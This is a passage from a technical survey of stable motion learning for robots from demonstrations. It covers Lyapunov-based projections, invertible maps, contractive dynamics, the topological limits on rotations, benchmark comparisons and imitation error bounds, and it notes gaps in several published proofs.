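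The corrected network converges from every starting state even before training, when its weights are random. Manek and Kolter also trained networks on simulated damped pendulums. For a chain of eight links, prediction error grew at first for both an ordinary network and a stable one. The ordinary network's error kept rising, while the stable network's error later fell because the simulated chain and the learned one both come to rest.

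In this test the network models something that moves by itself, and the theorem is about the model. When the network is a policy, its velocity is a command, and the guarantee applies to the robot's hand to the extent that the robot follows the commands. The distinction matters for *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023), which trains a model of a machine together with a controller and projects the model so that it is stable under that controller. If the projection makes the model differ from the real machine at states without data, the controller can fail on the machine even though the theorem still holds for the model.

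*Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) applies the projection to robot movements. Its correction subtracts the αL part from every proposed velocity, including those that already met the requirement. The motion is still stable, but the formula alters some velocities that needed no change.

Requiring L to be convex can also reduce accuracy. If L falls along a path, every later point has a lower L than the starting point. But a convex function cannot be higher at a point than it is everywhere on a curve surrounding that point. So no convex L permits a spiral drawn from the centre outwards to a target at its outer end.

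Manek and Kolter address this by passing the state through an invertible network F before it enters the convex one, so that the level curves of L can bend inward. They state the theorem for this version too, but the proof has a gap. The multiple of ‖x‖² is added without passing through F, and its gradient can cancel the gradient of the rest of L at a state away from the target. The formula then divides by zero. Using ‖F(x) − F(0)‖² instead would close the gap, provided that F has a smooth inverse.

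### Bending space with an invertible map

If an invertible network can bend L, it can also bend the motion itself, as Neumann and Steil did in 2015. The general recipe starts from the simplest stable system there is, dy/dt = −y, in which every point moves straight to the origin. A smooth map ψ with a smooth inverse connects it to the robot's space and sends the target to the origin. The policy is then

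dx/dt = −J(x)⁻¹ ψ(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of ψ. Take L = ½‖ψ(x)‖². By the chain rule, dL/dt = ψ(x)ᵀ J(x) dx/dt = −‖ψ(x)‖². This is negative unless ψ(x) = 0, and since ψ is invertible, that happens only at the target. Zhang, Beik-Mohammadi and Rozo, in *Learning Riemannian Stable Dynamical Systems via Diffeomorphisms*, prove the same for curved spaces. Training changes only the shape of ψ, so it affects how the hand gets to the target but not whether it does.

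For the arch, a suitable map is

ψ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − 4x₁(1 − x₁))

The coordinate change subtracts the height of the arch, which turns the demonstrated path into a straight line. The resulting policy is dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = 4x₁² − x₂. A hand released at (1, 0) follows the arch exactly to the origin, and a hand released anywhere else also ends there.

The hand may take an unexpected path to the target. If released at (3, 0), it climbs to a height of 9 before coming down to the target, though L falls throughout. This happens because the map continues the curve of the arch into a region with no demonstrations. A richer map fits the demonstrations better and the theorem still holds, but it also allows larger detours elsewhere, which the proof does not limit.

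The map in this example is a simple coupling layer, in which a network shifts some coordinates by an amount that depends only on the others. Shifting them back by the same amount inverts the layer, whatever function the network has learned. A stack of layers that alternate which coordinates they shift can represent complicated deformations. Another method moves every point along a learned flow for one unit of time, and running the flow backwards gives the inverse.

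Zhang, Zou and colleagues build ψ from layers of the form x + m(x), where m is a neural network, which does not guarantee that ψ is invertible. They argue that the derivative matrix is very unlikely to be singular. This is reasonable for any single state, but the proof needs the matrix to be invertible at every state. If its determinant is positive at one state and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between, and the velocity is undefined there. Their networks may well work in practice, but the design does not guarantee stability.

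### Building contraction into the derivatives

Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (NCDS), aim for contraction, so that a hand that someone pushes aside returns to a motion like the demonstrated one instead of merely ending at the same place. Two motions a small step z apart approach each other if zᵀJz is negative, where J is now the matrix of derivatives of the velocity. The network therefore outputs a matrix M(x), from which they form

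Ĵ(x) = −(M(x)ᵀM(x) + εI)

For any z other than zero, zᵀĴz = −‖Mz‖² − ε‖z‖², which is negative whatever the weights are. They obtain the velocity by adding up Ĵ along the straight line from a reference state x₀:

f(x) = f(x₀) + ∫₀¹ Ĵ(x₀ + t(x − x₀)) (x − x₀) dt

Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that f contracts for every choice of weights. This would follow if Ĵ were the matrix of derivatives of f, but that is true only when each row of Ĵ is the gradient of some function, which the network does not ensure. When a row is not a gradient, the integral still produces a velocity at each state, but the derivatives of f differ from Ĵ.

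Two hands that start close together can move far apart on their way to the target. Let x₀ be the target, with f(x₀) = 0. Let Ĵ be −1 times the identity matrix along one straight line to the target. Along a neighbouring line, let it be −10 times the identity, except very close to the target. The hands start on these lines, 1 unit from the target and 0.1 apart. After 0.2 units of time, one is still more than 0.8 from the target and the other is less than 0.2 away, so the gap between them has grown to more than 0.6.

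A weaker guarantee does hold for all weights. Multiplying the formula for f by x − x₀ shows that, when f(x₀) = 0, the squared distance to x₀ falls at every state, and every motion converges to x₀. If f(x₀) is not zero, motions end up within ‖f(x₀)‖/ε of x₀. In tests on handwriting, the average distance between neighbouring motions fell steadily for NCDS but not for any of three other methods. The trained networks may well contract where this distance was measured, but the proof doesn't establish contraction elsewhere.

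Requiring the distance to the equilibrium to keep falling brings back the restriction of SEDS. Contraction in the ordinary sense of distance imposes the same restriction, because a motion that contracts towards its equilibrium can't move away from it first. This probably explains much of the first column in the table below. The column gives the sum of the distances from the points on each path, demonstrated and reproduced, to the nearest points on the other, so a lower number means a closer match. Euclideanizing flow and Imitation flow are based on invertible maps.

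| Method | Handwriting, 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | Robot arm with 7 joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclideanizing flow | 0.72 | 3.23 | 10.22 | 5.11 |
| Imitation flow | 0.80 | 0.79 | 4.69 | 2.63 |
| SEDS | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4.85 | 2.69 |
| NCDS | 1.37 | 0.98 | 2.28 | 1.18 |

The results in four and eight dimensions are less informative about contraction. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues made these data by stacking two or four handwriting movements, and they let NCDS learn the motion in a compressed two-dimensional space, an advantage the other methods did not have. An invertible network then maps the motion into the full space, where it stays on a two-dimensional surface. The motion is still contracting there, provided the distance measure is transformed by the same map.

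The surface matters for the guarantee because almost any push moves an eight-dimensional state off it. The robot then has to return to the surface first, and the group notes that this part of the motion need not contract. Compression also saves time, since going from two to eight dimensions without it made a single step about 40 times slower. Computing the integral for f reliably requires an adaptive step size, so the computing time varies between commands, which is awkward for a robot that needs them at fixed intervals.

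### What the proofs take for granted

Each of these convergence proofs needs a function L that is zero only at the target and grows without limit far away. Without the second condition, L can keep falling while the state moves ever farther from the target. In L = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂², for example, the x₁ term never exceeds 1. A hand at (3, 1) has L = 1.9, but L can fall toward 1.64 as x₁ grows without limit and x₂ falls to 0.8. Squared distance grows without limit, and Manek and Kolter ensure that their L does too by adding a small multiple of ‖x‖². For an invertible map ψ, the equivalent condition is that ψ covers the whole space, since otherwise the straight path to the origin may run into the edge of the region it covers.

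The theorems also assume exact integration, so the step-size problem of NIVF remains. The projection is particularly vulnerable because it leaves motion at right angles to the gradient unchanged. Suppose the network proposes the velocity (1, 0) at every state near a target at the origin, with L = ½‖x‖² and α = 0.1. At (0, 0.01) this velocity is at right angles to the gradient, so the correction is tiny. In continuous time the hand would curve round the target and close in. With a step of 0.1 it jumps to about (0.1, 0.01), ten times further from the target. Subtracting the network's output at the target from every proposal removes this particular problem, since the proposals then shrink near the target.

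The robot also has to execute the velocity it receives. At x = (2, 1), the velocity (1, −3) lowers the squared distance. But if each direction has its own motor with a top speed of 1, the hand moves at (1, −1), and the distance increases. Slowing both motors by the same factor would have preserved the guarantee. Where L is nearly flat, the projection can also require impossible speeds. With αL = 0.25 and a slope of 0.01, the hand has to move at a speed of at least 25.

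Zhang, Beik-Mohammadi and Rozo separate direction from speed for a related reason. One network sets the direction, and multiplying that direction by any positive speed leaves the sign of dL/dt unchanged. When they used an ordinary network for the speed, its output was close to zero far from the demonstrations, so the hand would have moved very slowly towards the target. They replaced it with a network that returns to a speed of 1 where there are no data.

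Finally, each construction works with a single target, which either somebody supplies or the demonstrations share. If a camera error places that target 5 centimetres to the left of the cup, the hand is still guaranteed to converge to the target.

### Why rotations are different

So far the state has been a point in ordinary space. A robot hand also has an orientation. The orientations of a rigid body form a space called SO(3), in which turning far enough in one direction leads back to the start. No continuous vector field on this space has a single stable target that attracts every state.

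A circle already shows the reason. Let θ be the angle of a wrist that turns freely, with the target at 0, and let

dθ/dt = −sin θ

The wrist turns back towards 0 from either side, but the velocity is also zero at θ = 180°, so a wrist that starts exactly there stays there. Any continuous velocity formula with a stable target must also be zero somewhere else on the circle. Near the target, the velocities on the two sides point in opposite directions, so the velocity must change sign, and therefore pass through zero, somewhere on the long way round.

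Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, prove the general result that a region of attraction must be contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a single point without tearing or leaving the region. The motion itself provides the shrinking, because all states in the region move to the target over time. A circle, a sphere and SO(3) cannot shrink in this way, so none of them can be a region of attraction. The obstruction remains when the state also includes position or speed.

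Stability is essential to the theorem. Under dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2), every motion on the circle ends at 0 because the wrist always turns the same way, but a slight nudge past the target makes it turn almost a full circle to get back.

Any of the stable learners can be applied to an angle by treating it as a number on a line, but this can cause needless rotation. Bhat and Bernstein show that a controller of this type turns a wrist at 720° back twice to reach 0, even though the wrist is already in the desired orientation. They call this unwinding. Always choosing the equivalent angle between −180° and 180° prevents it, but makes the command jump at the half turn.

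Methods for learning rotational motions therefore guarantee slightly less. In *Learning Stable Vector Fields on Lie Groups*, Urain, Tateo and Peters (2022) cut the circle open opposite the target and learn an invertible map on the angles between −180° and 180°. The map leaves angles near both ends unchanged, so the ends still match when the circle is closed again. On SO(3), they leave out the orientations exactly half a turn from the target and set the velocity at those orientations to zero. Motions from all other orientations converge to the target. *Global Attitude Synchronization for Heterogeneous Multi-agent Systems on SO(3)* (2025) defines this as almost global stability, meaning that the states left out have zero volume.

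Urain and colleagues compared their map with two ordinary invertible networks on 22 handwriting shapes projected onto a sphere. All three fitted the demonstrations about equally well, but from random starting points, some motions of the ordinary networks failed to converge. They oscillated around the point opposite the target, where those networks' maps were no longer invertible. Urain and colleagues' own map, however, cannot deform the region near that point, which may limit how well it learns movements with large changes of orientation.

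Zhang, Beik-Mohammadi and Rozo call their guarantee on curved spaces "quasi-global". On a sphere, it excludes the point opposite the target. All 1,000 motions they started from random points converged, which is consistent with the theorem because a random draw has no chance of hitting one exact point. Starting near that point can still slow convergence. With dθ/dt = −sin θ, a wrist takes as long to move from 179° to 90° as from 90° to 1°.

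Their robot tests represent orientation with unit quaternions, lists of four numbers that form a sphere in four dimensions. Opposite quaternions represent the same physical orientation, so the excluded point represents the same orientation as the target. Unless the software picks the nearer of the two quaternions, a hand already at the target orientation could make a full turn, which is another case of unwinding.

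NCDS keeps orientations less than half a turn from a reference, so its proof does not cover half turns either. A policy on joint angles can avoid the issue if every joint has end stops, because a range of angles with two ends can shrink to a point.

Engineers can also give up continuity. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) states that no continuous feedback can bring a pendulum upright from every state, but feedback with a single switch can. *Global Attitude Synchronization* similarly uses switching to reach every orientation in SO(3). The method in *Semi-Global Attitude Controls Bypassing the Topological Obstruction on SO(3)* (Lee, Chang and Eun, 2017) covers all of SO(3) without jumps during the motion, which is possible only because its command depends on more than the current state.

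The same limit applies to obstacles. If a hand moves in a plane and must stay out of a round area, the remaining space has a hole and cannot shrink to a point. Any continuous policy must then fail to reach the target from some starting state. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues bend the velocities of NCDS around a known obstacle and state that the system still contracts, but this cannot be true from every starting state. The false equilibrium that Vats and colleagues described in front of an obstacle therefore reflects this limit, not just a flaw in one avoidance method.

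### Contact, repeated motion and several goals

Contact breaks the assumption that the hand moves as the policy commands. If a calibration error puts the target 1 centimetre below the surface of a table, the hand stops at the surface, L stops falling, and the low-level controller may keep pressing. The same position can also call for different actions depending on whether the hand is touching something, and a policy whose only input is position cannot respond differently in the two cases. A proof that covers contact would need to include forces in the state and model what happens on impact.

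Impacts don't remove topological limits on global stability. *On topological obstructions to global stabilization* (2017) considers an inverted pendulum whose rod cannot drop below the plane containing its pivot. The motion that rules out global stability for a pendulum without the plane still exists when the plane is present, regardless of how the rod's impact with it is modelled.

Wiping a table or walking requires a closed curve as the target. A simple example in the plane, with r the distance from the centre and φ the angle, is

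dr/dt = r(1 − r), dφ/dt = 1

With L = ½(r − 1)², dL/dt is −r(r − 1)², so motions converge to the circle of radius 1 and keep going round it, except that a hand starting exactly at the centre stays there. Jongeneel and Moulay note in *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization* that this is another purely topological limit, since a circle cannot attract the whole plane. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) extends the projection to targets such as this circle. NCDS cannot learn a repeated motion this way, because a contracting system whose velocity depends only on the state must come to rest.

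A task with several goals violates the condition that L is zero at only one target. On a line with two stable goals, the velocity must change sign between them, so there is a state between the goals from which the hand reaches neither. A small error near that state determines which goal the hand reaches, and proving convergence to each goal does not establish which one is right.

Auddy and colleagues keep the goals separate by using one large network to generate a different stable model, with its own L, for each of up to 26 movements. A short list of numbers selects the movement. The proof applies only after this selection, so it does not protect against selecting the wrong movement.

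A moving goal is easier to handle. Urain and colleagues define velocities relative to the target's current position, so the policy needs no retraining when a pot moves. However, the hand lags behind a moving pot. Under dx/dt = −(x − x*), a target moving steadily at 10 centimetres per second stays 10 centimetres ahead of the hand, which closes the gap only after the target stops.

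## Robot experiments away from the demonstrations

A proof of convergence doesn't determine the path a motion takes, so experiments away from the demonstrations can measure both whether the motion reaches the target and whether it resembles what a person would have done from the same state. The first is easy to measure by counting the motions that end close to the target. The second is much harder because nobody demonstrated the movement from that state.

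### When a stable motion takes a bad route

In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2020) had nine participants teach a robot arm to touch a circle, close a box lid, press two pegs and draw an S on a whiteboard. They trained four learning algorithms on each person's demonstrations and ran every model on a real arm from four starting positions. One was near the demonstrated starts, two were further from the target and one was closer to it. Five paid online raters watched each of the 720 videos and rated whether the robot had completed the task efficiently and safely.

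One of the four learners, a later method by Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, guarantees that motions converge to the goal. In the reaching task, it often took long, unpredictable paths from the two far positions, and the arm often hit the table. In the writing task, from the farthest position, it often drew a long L-shaped curve instead of an S. That motion was mostly smooth and safe, but raters marked it as incomplete because the task was to draw the S. From the position closest to the target, the same learner did acceptably on every task.

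These ratings combine reaching the goal and the route taken in one score, and they measure whether people accept a motion, not whether they would have moved the same way. They are still useful because Rana and colleagues found that mean squared error, the usual measure, did not always predict how well a learner would do from a new position.

*Open-source benchmarking for learned reaching motion generation in robotics* (Lemme, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2015) offers ten performance measures based on a set of recorded human motions. The software, *Amarsi Benchmark Framework* (Lemme and Khansari-Zadeh, 2014), also disturbs the motion while it runs. Many later studies use simpler tests that count how many motions reach the target from new starting points and measure path errors only from the demonstrated ones.

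### Starting beside a demonstration

Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, measure path errors from new starting points. Their policy has a hidden state governed by a network that contracts for every setting of its weights. A linear map and an invertible network turn the hidden state into a planned robot state. A plan that begins near a demonstrated starting point should therefore soon join the demonstrated path.

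The group used all 30 shapes in the LASA data set, once with position as the state (two dimensions) and once with position and velocity (four). They also used Robomimic, a collection of manipulation tasks that people demonstrated by remote control. For Robomimic, the state was either the hand's position and orientation (six dimensions) or the angles and velocities of seven joints (14 dimensions).

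Each unseen start was drawn from a ball around the first state of a randomly chosen demonstration, with a radius of 10% of that state's distance from the origin. The target of every LASA movement is at the origin, so in two dimensions the pen started no further from the demonstrated start than a tenth of that start's distance to the target. In Robomimic the origin is only the zero of the coordinate system, so the radius is not a fraction of the distance to the target.

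The researchers then compared each motion with the existing demonstrations, giving more weight to demonstrations that started nearby. The table gives the mean squared error for motions from unseen starting points. Behavioural cloning is plain imitation without a guarantee, and the two stable baselines guarantee convergence to the target but not contraction.

| Method | LASA, 2 dimensions | LASA, 4 dimensions | Robomimic, 6 dimensions | Robomimic, 14 dimensions |
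|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 8.63 | 19.25 | 11.05 | 44.98 |
| Stable, learned Lyapunov function | 2.73 | 3.65 | 1.58 | 6.88 |
| Stable, invertible map | 1.78 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 11.10 |
| Contractive policy | 0.32 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 2.68 |

In two dimensions, all four methods had errors between 0.02 and 0.04 from the demonstrated starts, so the large differences appear only away from them. With a radius of 25%, the contractive policy's error rose to 0.57 and the best baseline's to 2.67. When Abyaneh and colleagues replaced the contracting network with an ordinary recurrent one, some motions diverged, which supports their view that contraction causes the improvement. The advantage is less clear for Robomimic in six dimensions, where the best baseline's error varied by ±0.81.

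Using this measure assumes that a robot starting away from the demonstrated path should rejoin it. This is reasonable for handwriting, where the aim is to reproduce the path. But a person reaching for a cup from a slightly different position might well go straight to it, and the measure would count that as an error. A low score therefore shows that the robot's motion resembles the demonstrations, though a person starting from the same place might move differently.

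Abyaneh and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this error. The limit is the error on the demonstrated starts plus a term that grows with the distance from those starts and shrinks with faster contraction. Their proof wrongly adds squared errors as if they were distances. Two errors of 1 in the same direction make an error of 2, whose square is 4, but adding their squares gives only 2. Doubling both terms repairs the argument. They also estimate one constant in the formula by random sampling, so the published limits, such as 0.49 for two-dimensional handwriting, are estimates. Every measured average was still below its limit.

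The group tested the robots in a simulator, using 50 new starts for an arm on a lifting task and 50 for a wheeled robot following a wavy line. It reports the path error for each but no baseline, and does not say how often the arm lifted the object. Path error is a poor substitute for that because the state does not include the object's position and the demonstrations end in different places. A policy trained on many of them contracts towards an average path, which may lead the gripper to a spot beside the object.

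### Orientations and several arms

Boetius, Abdelnaby and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds*, learn movements whose state includes an orientation. Their method, sNMODE, applies Manek and Kolter's correction in curved spaces. They also subtract the network's output at the target from every proposed velocity, which makes the target an equilibrium. Without this step, some training runs broke down, and in others the equilibrium seemed to shift. They point to a similar problem in the method of Zhang, Beik-Mohammadi and Rozo, where motions converge to some equilibrium but training does not force it to be the one the user wants.

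The paper's proof has a gap. It requires a Lyapunov function whose only local minimum is at the target, and the paper builds this function by applying a convex function C to the pair (H(x), x), where H is any smooth network. This construction allows other local minima, because C(h, x) = h is convex and gives H(x) itself, which can have any number of them. The gradient is zero at these extra minima, so the correction fails there. The trained networks may not have any, but the design does not rule them out.

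For the main tests, Boetius and colleagues transferred LASA shapes to two curved spaces, one of them the sphere of unit quaternions. They stretched the strokes to cover more of each space, because an earlier version of this benchmark kept every stroke close to the target, where a curved space is almost flat. On five difficult shapes on the sphere, the root mean square distance between demonstrated and learned motions was between 0.10 and 0.33, compared with 0.93 to 1.39 for an earlier method based on Gaussian mixtures. For unit quaternions, a distance of 0.11 corresponds to a rotation of about 13 degrees.

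They then trained one network to move up to nine arms at once, each performing its own task. Each arm's pose has six degrees of freedom, so the state for nine arms had 54 dimensions. The error did not grow with the number of arms, and training time grew only linearly.

All of these are training errors, measured on the demonstrations the network learned from. They show that the method can fit complicated movements in many dimensions, but not whether movements that start elsewhere reach the target or resemble the demonstrations. In the only test from unseen starting poses, a real robot arm trained on 20 demonstrations correctly picked up a book lying flat and stood it on a shelf. Boetius and colleagues show the motion in pictures and a video but report neither the number of attempts nor the error, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often.

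### Several correct routes

If half the demonstrators pass to the left of a vase and half to the right, a learner that produces one velocity per state may average the two and lead the robot's hand into the vase. Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Dynamics Flow*, avoid this with flow matching, a method for generating random samples that resemble the training data. At each state, the computer draws a random vector and moves it along a learned flow for one unit of auxiliary time, and the resulting vector is the robot's velocity. Different draws can give different velocities, so the same policy can go left one time and right another.

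Their method, Stable Flow Matching Dynamical Systems, steers this process so that every velocity lowers a Lyapunov function. A network ψ maps the robot's state x to a latent state y, and the function is

L(x) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x*)‖²

If the latent target is at the origin, L falls whenever y · ẏ < 0. The latent velocities that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane through zero velocity. The random vector may start outside this half-space. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues shift the plane inwards by a small margin and measure the vector's distance d to the shifted half-space. The flow must reduce d at a rate of at least λd, so d shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λτ) over the auxiliary time τ.

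Suppose the latent state is y = (2, 0), the margin is 0.1, λ is 5 and the random vector is (1, 0.5). L falls if the first component of the velocity is negative. The vector starts at a distance of 1.1 from the shifted half-space, and at most 0.0074 of that distance remains at the end of the flow, so the first component is −0.0926 or lower and L falls. The second component is free, and the network can use it to choose a side of the vase. Earlier methods with latent Lyapunov functions didn't allow this choice because they pointed the latent velocity straight at the target.

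The method has a soft and a hard version. In the soft version, training penalizes the flow where it breaks the requirement at randomly drawn states and vectors. It also penalizes velocities that point out of the workspace, much like the border constraint in NIVF. As in NIVF, this guarantees nothing between the samples. The hard version changes the flow itself at every state, using the same kind of correction that Manek and Kolter apply to a finished velocity.

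Both versions need x* to be the only state that ψ maps to the latent target, so that L is zero only at x*. The soft version only encourages this through its penalty. The hard version ensures it by using an invertible ψ, whose inverse also converts the corrected latent velocities back into robot velocities.

To deal with the step-size problem, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues require L to fall over a whole step of length Δt, which replaces the half-space with a ball:

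‖ẏ + y/Δt‖ < ‖y‖/Δt

For y = (2, 0) and steps of 0.1, the permitted velocities lie within 20 units of (−20, 0), so the latent state can't overshoot far enough to raise L. But the step takes place in the robot's own space, so L can still increase if ψ bends sharply within one step.

The randomness also complicates the proof, because Lyapunov's argument follows L along a smooth motion. If the computer draws a new random vector at every instant, the velocity jumps about and there is no differential equation to analyse. The proof therefore covers only motions for which the computer draws one vector at the start, then holds it constant or changes it by a fixed rule. Each possible draw gives an ordinary dynamical system that converges.

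In most of the tests, the computer drew a new vector at every step, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. On LASA, the group ran tests with and without redrawing the vector, and the results were similar. This is to be expected, because if the step condition holds for every possible draw, L falls at each step whichever vector is drawn.

### Arrival in two, six and 1,682 dimensions

The group tested the method on LASA and on a new set of ten planar movements, each with three to six crossing paths. The first column below is the root mean square path error on LASA. For the new set, the table gives the average distance from the generated paths to the nearest demonstrated points and from the demonstrated paths to the nearest generated points, both in thousandths. The second distance is large when the policy misses some of the demonstrated routes. PUMA is an earlier stable learner that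 also relies on a penalty.

| Method | LASA, path error | LASA, not arriving | Several routes, generated to demonstrated | Several routes, demonstrated to generated | Several routes, not arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, no constraint | 2.14 | 40.2% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 28.0% |
| Soft version | 2.40 | 0% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Hard version | 2.66 | 0% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0% |
| Euclideanizing flow | 2.93 | 2.1% | 2.5 | 94.1 | 23.1% |
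| PUMA | 2.20 | 0% | 4.0 | 51.7 | 0% |

On LASA, flow matching without a constraint fitted the strokes best but was the least reliable, as 40% of its motions from other starting points failed. On the movements with several routes, both older methods left many of the demonstrated points far from any path they generated. The Euclideanizing flow is proven to converge in continuous time, but 23% of its motions did not reach the goal, probably because its map bends too sharply for the step size.

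The path-error and arrival columns come from different runs. The group measured path errors on motions from the demonstrated starts, but counted arrivals over 900 motions per model, which also included other starts. They did not measure how closely motions outside the data resembled the demonstrations, although they noticed that some motions of the hard version left the demonstrated routes midway before reaching the target.

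Results were similar for a simulated pouring task whose state was the bottle's full pose. Without a constraint, 21% of 4,064 motions from a grid of starting points failed to reach the target, compared with under 0.13% with the soft constraint and under 0.03% with the hard one. The soft constraint also followed the demonstrations more closely.

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues trained a real humanoid robot with 15 demonstrations to insert a cylinder into a container with its left hand, and they disturbed it during the motion. It succeeded from most starting poses, including unseen ones. A few attempts failed because the arm reached the limits of its workspace or was about to hit the robot's own body. The group does not give the number of attempts. The learned velocities converge in theory, but the state contains only the pose of the hand, so the policy has no information about the elbow. The software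 also approximated ψ's derivatives to run fast enough, so it did not compute exactly the system in the proof.

The largest test simulated two chemicals that spread and react on a grid of 29 by 29 points, which gives 1,682 concentrations. In the training data, spots multiply until they fill the grid and the pattern stops changing. Both versions of the method were run from 1,024 random states. The hard version reached the final pattern every time, but it let some concentrations leave the range found in the training data on the way. The soft version kept them within that range but settled at a false equilibrium in 24 runs. Flow matching without a constraint never reached the final pattern.

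Resemblance away from the data can also be measured here, because anyone can simulate the chemistry from a new start. The group compared the model with the chemistry for the ten training runs, but for the random states it reports only whether the model reached the spotted pattern. The comparison would have been interesting there because the chemical equations have a second resting state. If the second chemical is absent everywhere, none can form, and the first fills the grid. A model that converges to the spotted pattern from every start must therefore be wrong about starts without the second chemical.

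### What the tests leave out

When a learner has a valid proof, a failure rate of zero on LASA mainly confirms that the software is correct and the steps are small enough. The benchmark consists of short pen strokes that all end at one known point. In the simulation, the computer knows the exact state, the hand moves exactly as commanded, and there are no obstacles. LASA results are therefore weak evidence of how a robot would behave in a kitchen, but they are useful for comparing how accurately stable learners fit curved paths and for exposing unstable ones.

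Extra weight on the arm is enough to break the assumption about commands. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems*, a 2026 paper on controlling arms with unknown dynamics, describes a test with an added load of 1 kilogram. The tracking error of Binny and colleagues' stable, obstacle-avoiding learner rose to 27 millimetres, compared with 4 millimetres for a controller that compensates for unknown forces as it runs.

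Knowing the state exactly is also unrealistic when the robot relies on cameras. *POIL* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) builds a stable system on points that cameras track on the object in the robot's hand, such as the handle of a mug, and needs only one demonstration. Its convergence proof assumes that the object is rigid and covers only the final phase, when the nearest point of the reference path is its end. The proof does not cover the approach or a tracker that loses sight of the handle.

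Large robot models have no convergence proof, but their tests vary the scene much more than tests of stable learners do. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for these models, includes tests with moved objects, obstacles in the path, and changes to the camera calibration or the robot's starting state. One model, trained for robustness with ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, scored 92% on other tasks when the robot's starting state changed, 96% with an obstacle in the path, and 21% when the camera calibration changed. Most experiments on stable learners change only the robot's starting state, which was one of the easier changes for this model.

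## Theorems on imitation: when small errors grow

Theorems on imitation concern how far a learned motion strays from the demonstrated one along the way. They compare two runs from the same starting state, one under the demonstrator (the expert, in this literature) and one under the learned policy. Most of them rest on a simple recursion:

e(t+1) = ρ·e(t) + ε

Here e(t) is the gap between the two runs after t steps, ε is the error that the learned policy adds at each step, and ρ is the factor by which the closed loop multiplies an existing gap. If the gap starts at zero, after 100 steps it is just under 10ε for ρ = 0.9, 100ε for ρ = 1, and about 138,000ε for ρ = 1.1. With ε = 0.01 mm, these gaps are about 0.1 mm, 1 mm and 1.4 m. Better training reduces ε, but at ρ = 1.1 a tenfold reduction only delays the gap from reaching a given size by about 24 steps.

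### Stability of the expert or of the learner

The expert and the learned policy each form a closed loop with the robot, and ρ can describe either loop. Suppose the expert is at state x* and the learner is at state x. One way to analyse the next step is to consider what the learned policy would have done at x*. Then ρ describes the learner's loop, and ε is the learner's error at a demonstrated state, which can be measured from the recordings. The other way is to consider what the expert would have done at x. Then ρ describes the expert's loop, which is usually stable, but ε is the learner's error at a state that does not appear in the demonstrations.

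For example, suppose a machine follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), where u is the action. The expert chooses u = −0.7x, which halves x at every step. If all the demonstrations start at 0, the learner only sees that the right action at 0 is 0. The policy u = ε − 0.1x fits these demonstrations with an error of ε, but it gives x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + ε, which multiplies any gap from the expert's state at 0 by 1.1 at each step and adds ε. The expert's stability doesn't prevent this, because the learner's action error at state x is ε + 0.6x, which grows with the gap.

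The property that the learner's loop needs is incremental stability, which is contraction for a system that moves in steps and receives inputs. Two runs x and x′ with inputs u and u′ must satisfy

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

for some C and some ρ below 1, where k runs from 1 to t. The effect of a different start fades, and so does the effect of each different input. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learner's loop has this property, its error when it runs by itself is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's states. L limits how quickly the policy's action can change with the state. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9 the factor is 30, however long the task is.

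### How many demonstrations a stable expert needs

Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, work out how much data imitation takes when both the expert and the learner have to be stable in this way. Their definition, incremental gain stability, also covers systems in which gaps close more slowly than exponentially. When all gaps and disturbances are smaller than 1, it reads

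Σ ‖Δ(t)‖ᵃ ≤ ζ‖Δ(0)‖^α + γ Σ ‖u(t)‖

Δ(t) is the gap between two runs, one of which receives the disturbances u(t), and ζ, α and γ are constants. The exponent a is at least 1 and measures how slowly small gaps close. Contracting systems have a = 1.

To see what a larger exponent means, take one of their examples:

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηx(t)·|x(t)| / (1 + |x(t)|) + ηu(t)

Near 0, the pull towards the target is proportional to x², so it almost vanishes, and a = 2. A constant action error of 0.0001 holds the state at about 0.01. In a contracting system with the pull −ηx, the same error would hold it at 0.0001, a hundred times closer to the target.

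Let E be the tolerated difference between the learner's actions and the expert's, added up along the learner's own path and averaged over starting states. Tu and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations required is of the order of

q · T^(2a − 2/a) / E^(2a)

where T is the number of steps and q is the effective number of parameters in the policy. For a contracting system this is q/E², and the length of the task drops out. At a = 2 it is q·T³/E⁴, so a task twice as long needs eight times as many demonstrations, and halving the tolerance needs sixteen times as many. The number grows more slowly than the length of the task only if a is below about 1.28. Tu and colleagues report that simulations of such systems, and of a four-legged robot, showed the predicted pattern.

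The theorem assumes a known model of how the machine responds to actions, because without one the learner could not restrict its search to stable policies. The expert's policy must also be one the learner can represent. New runs must start from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so the theorem bounds how far the learner strays from the demonstrator for typical starts, but not for starts outside that distribution.

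### Two machines with identical demonstrations

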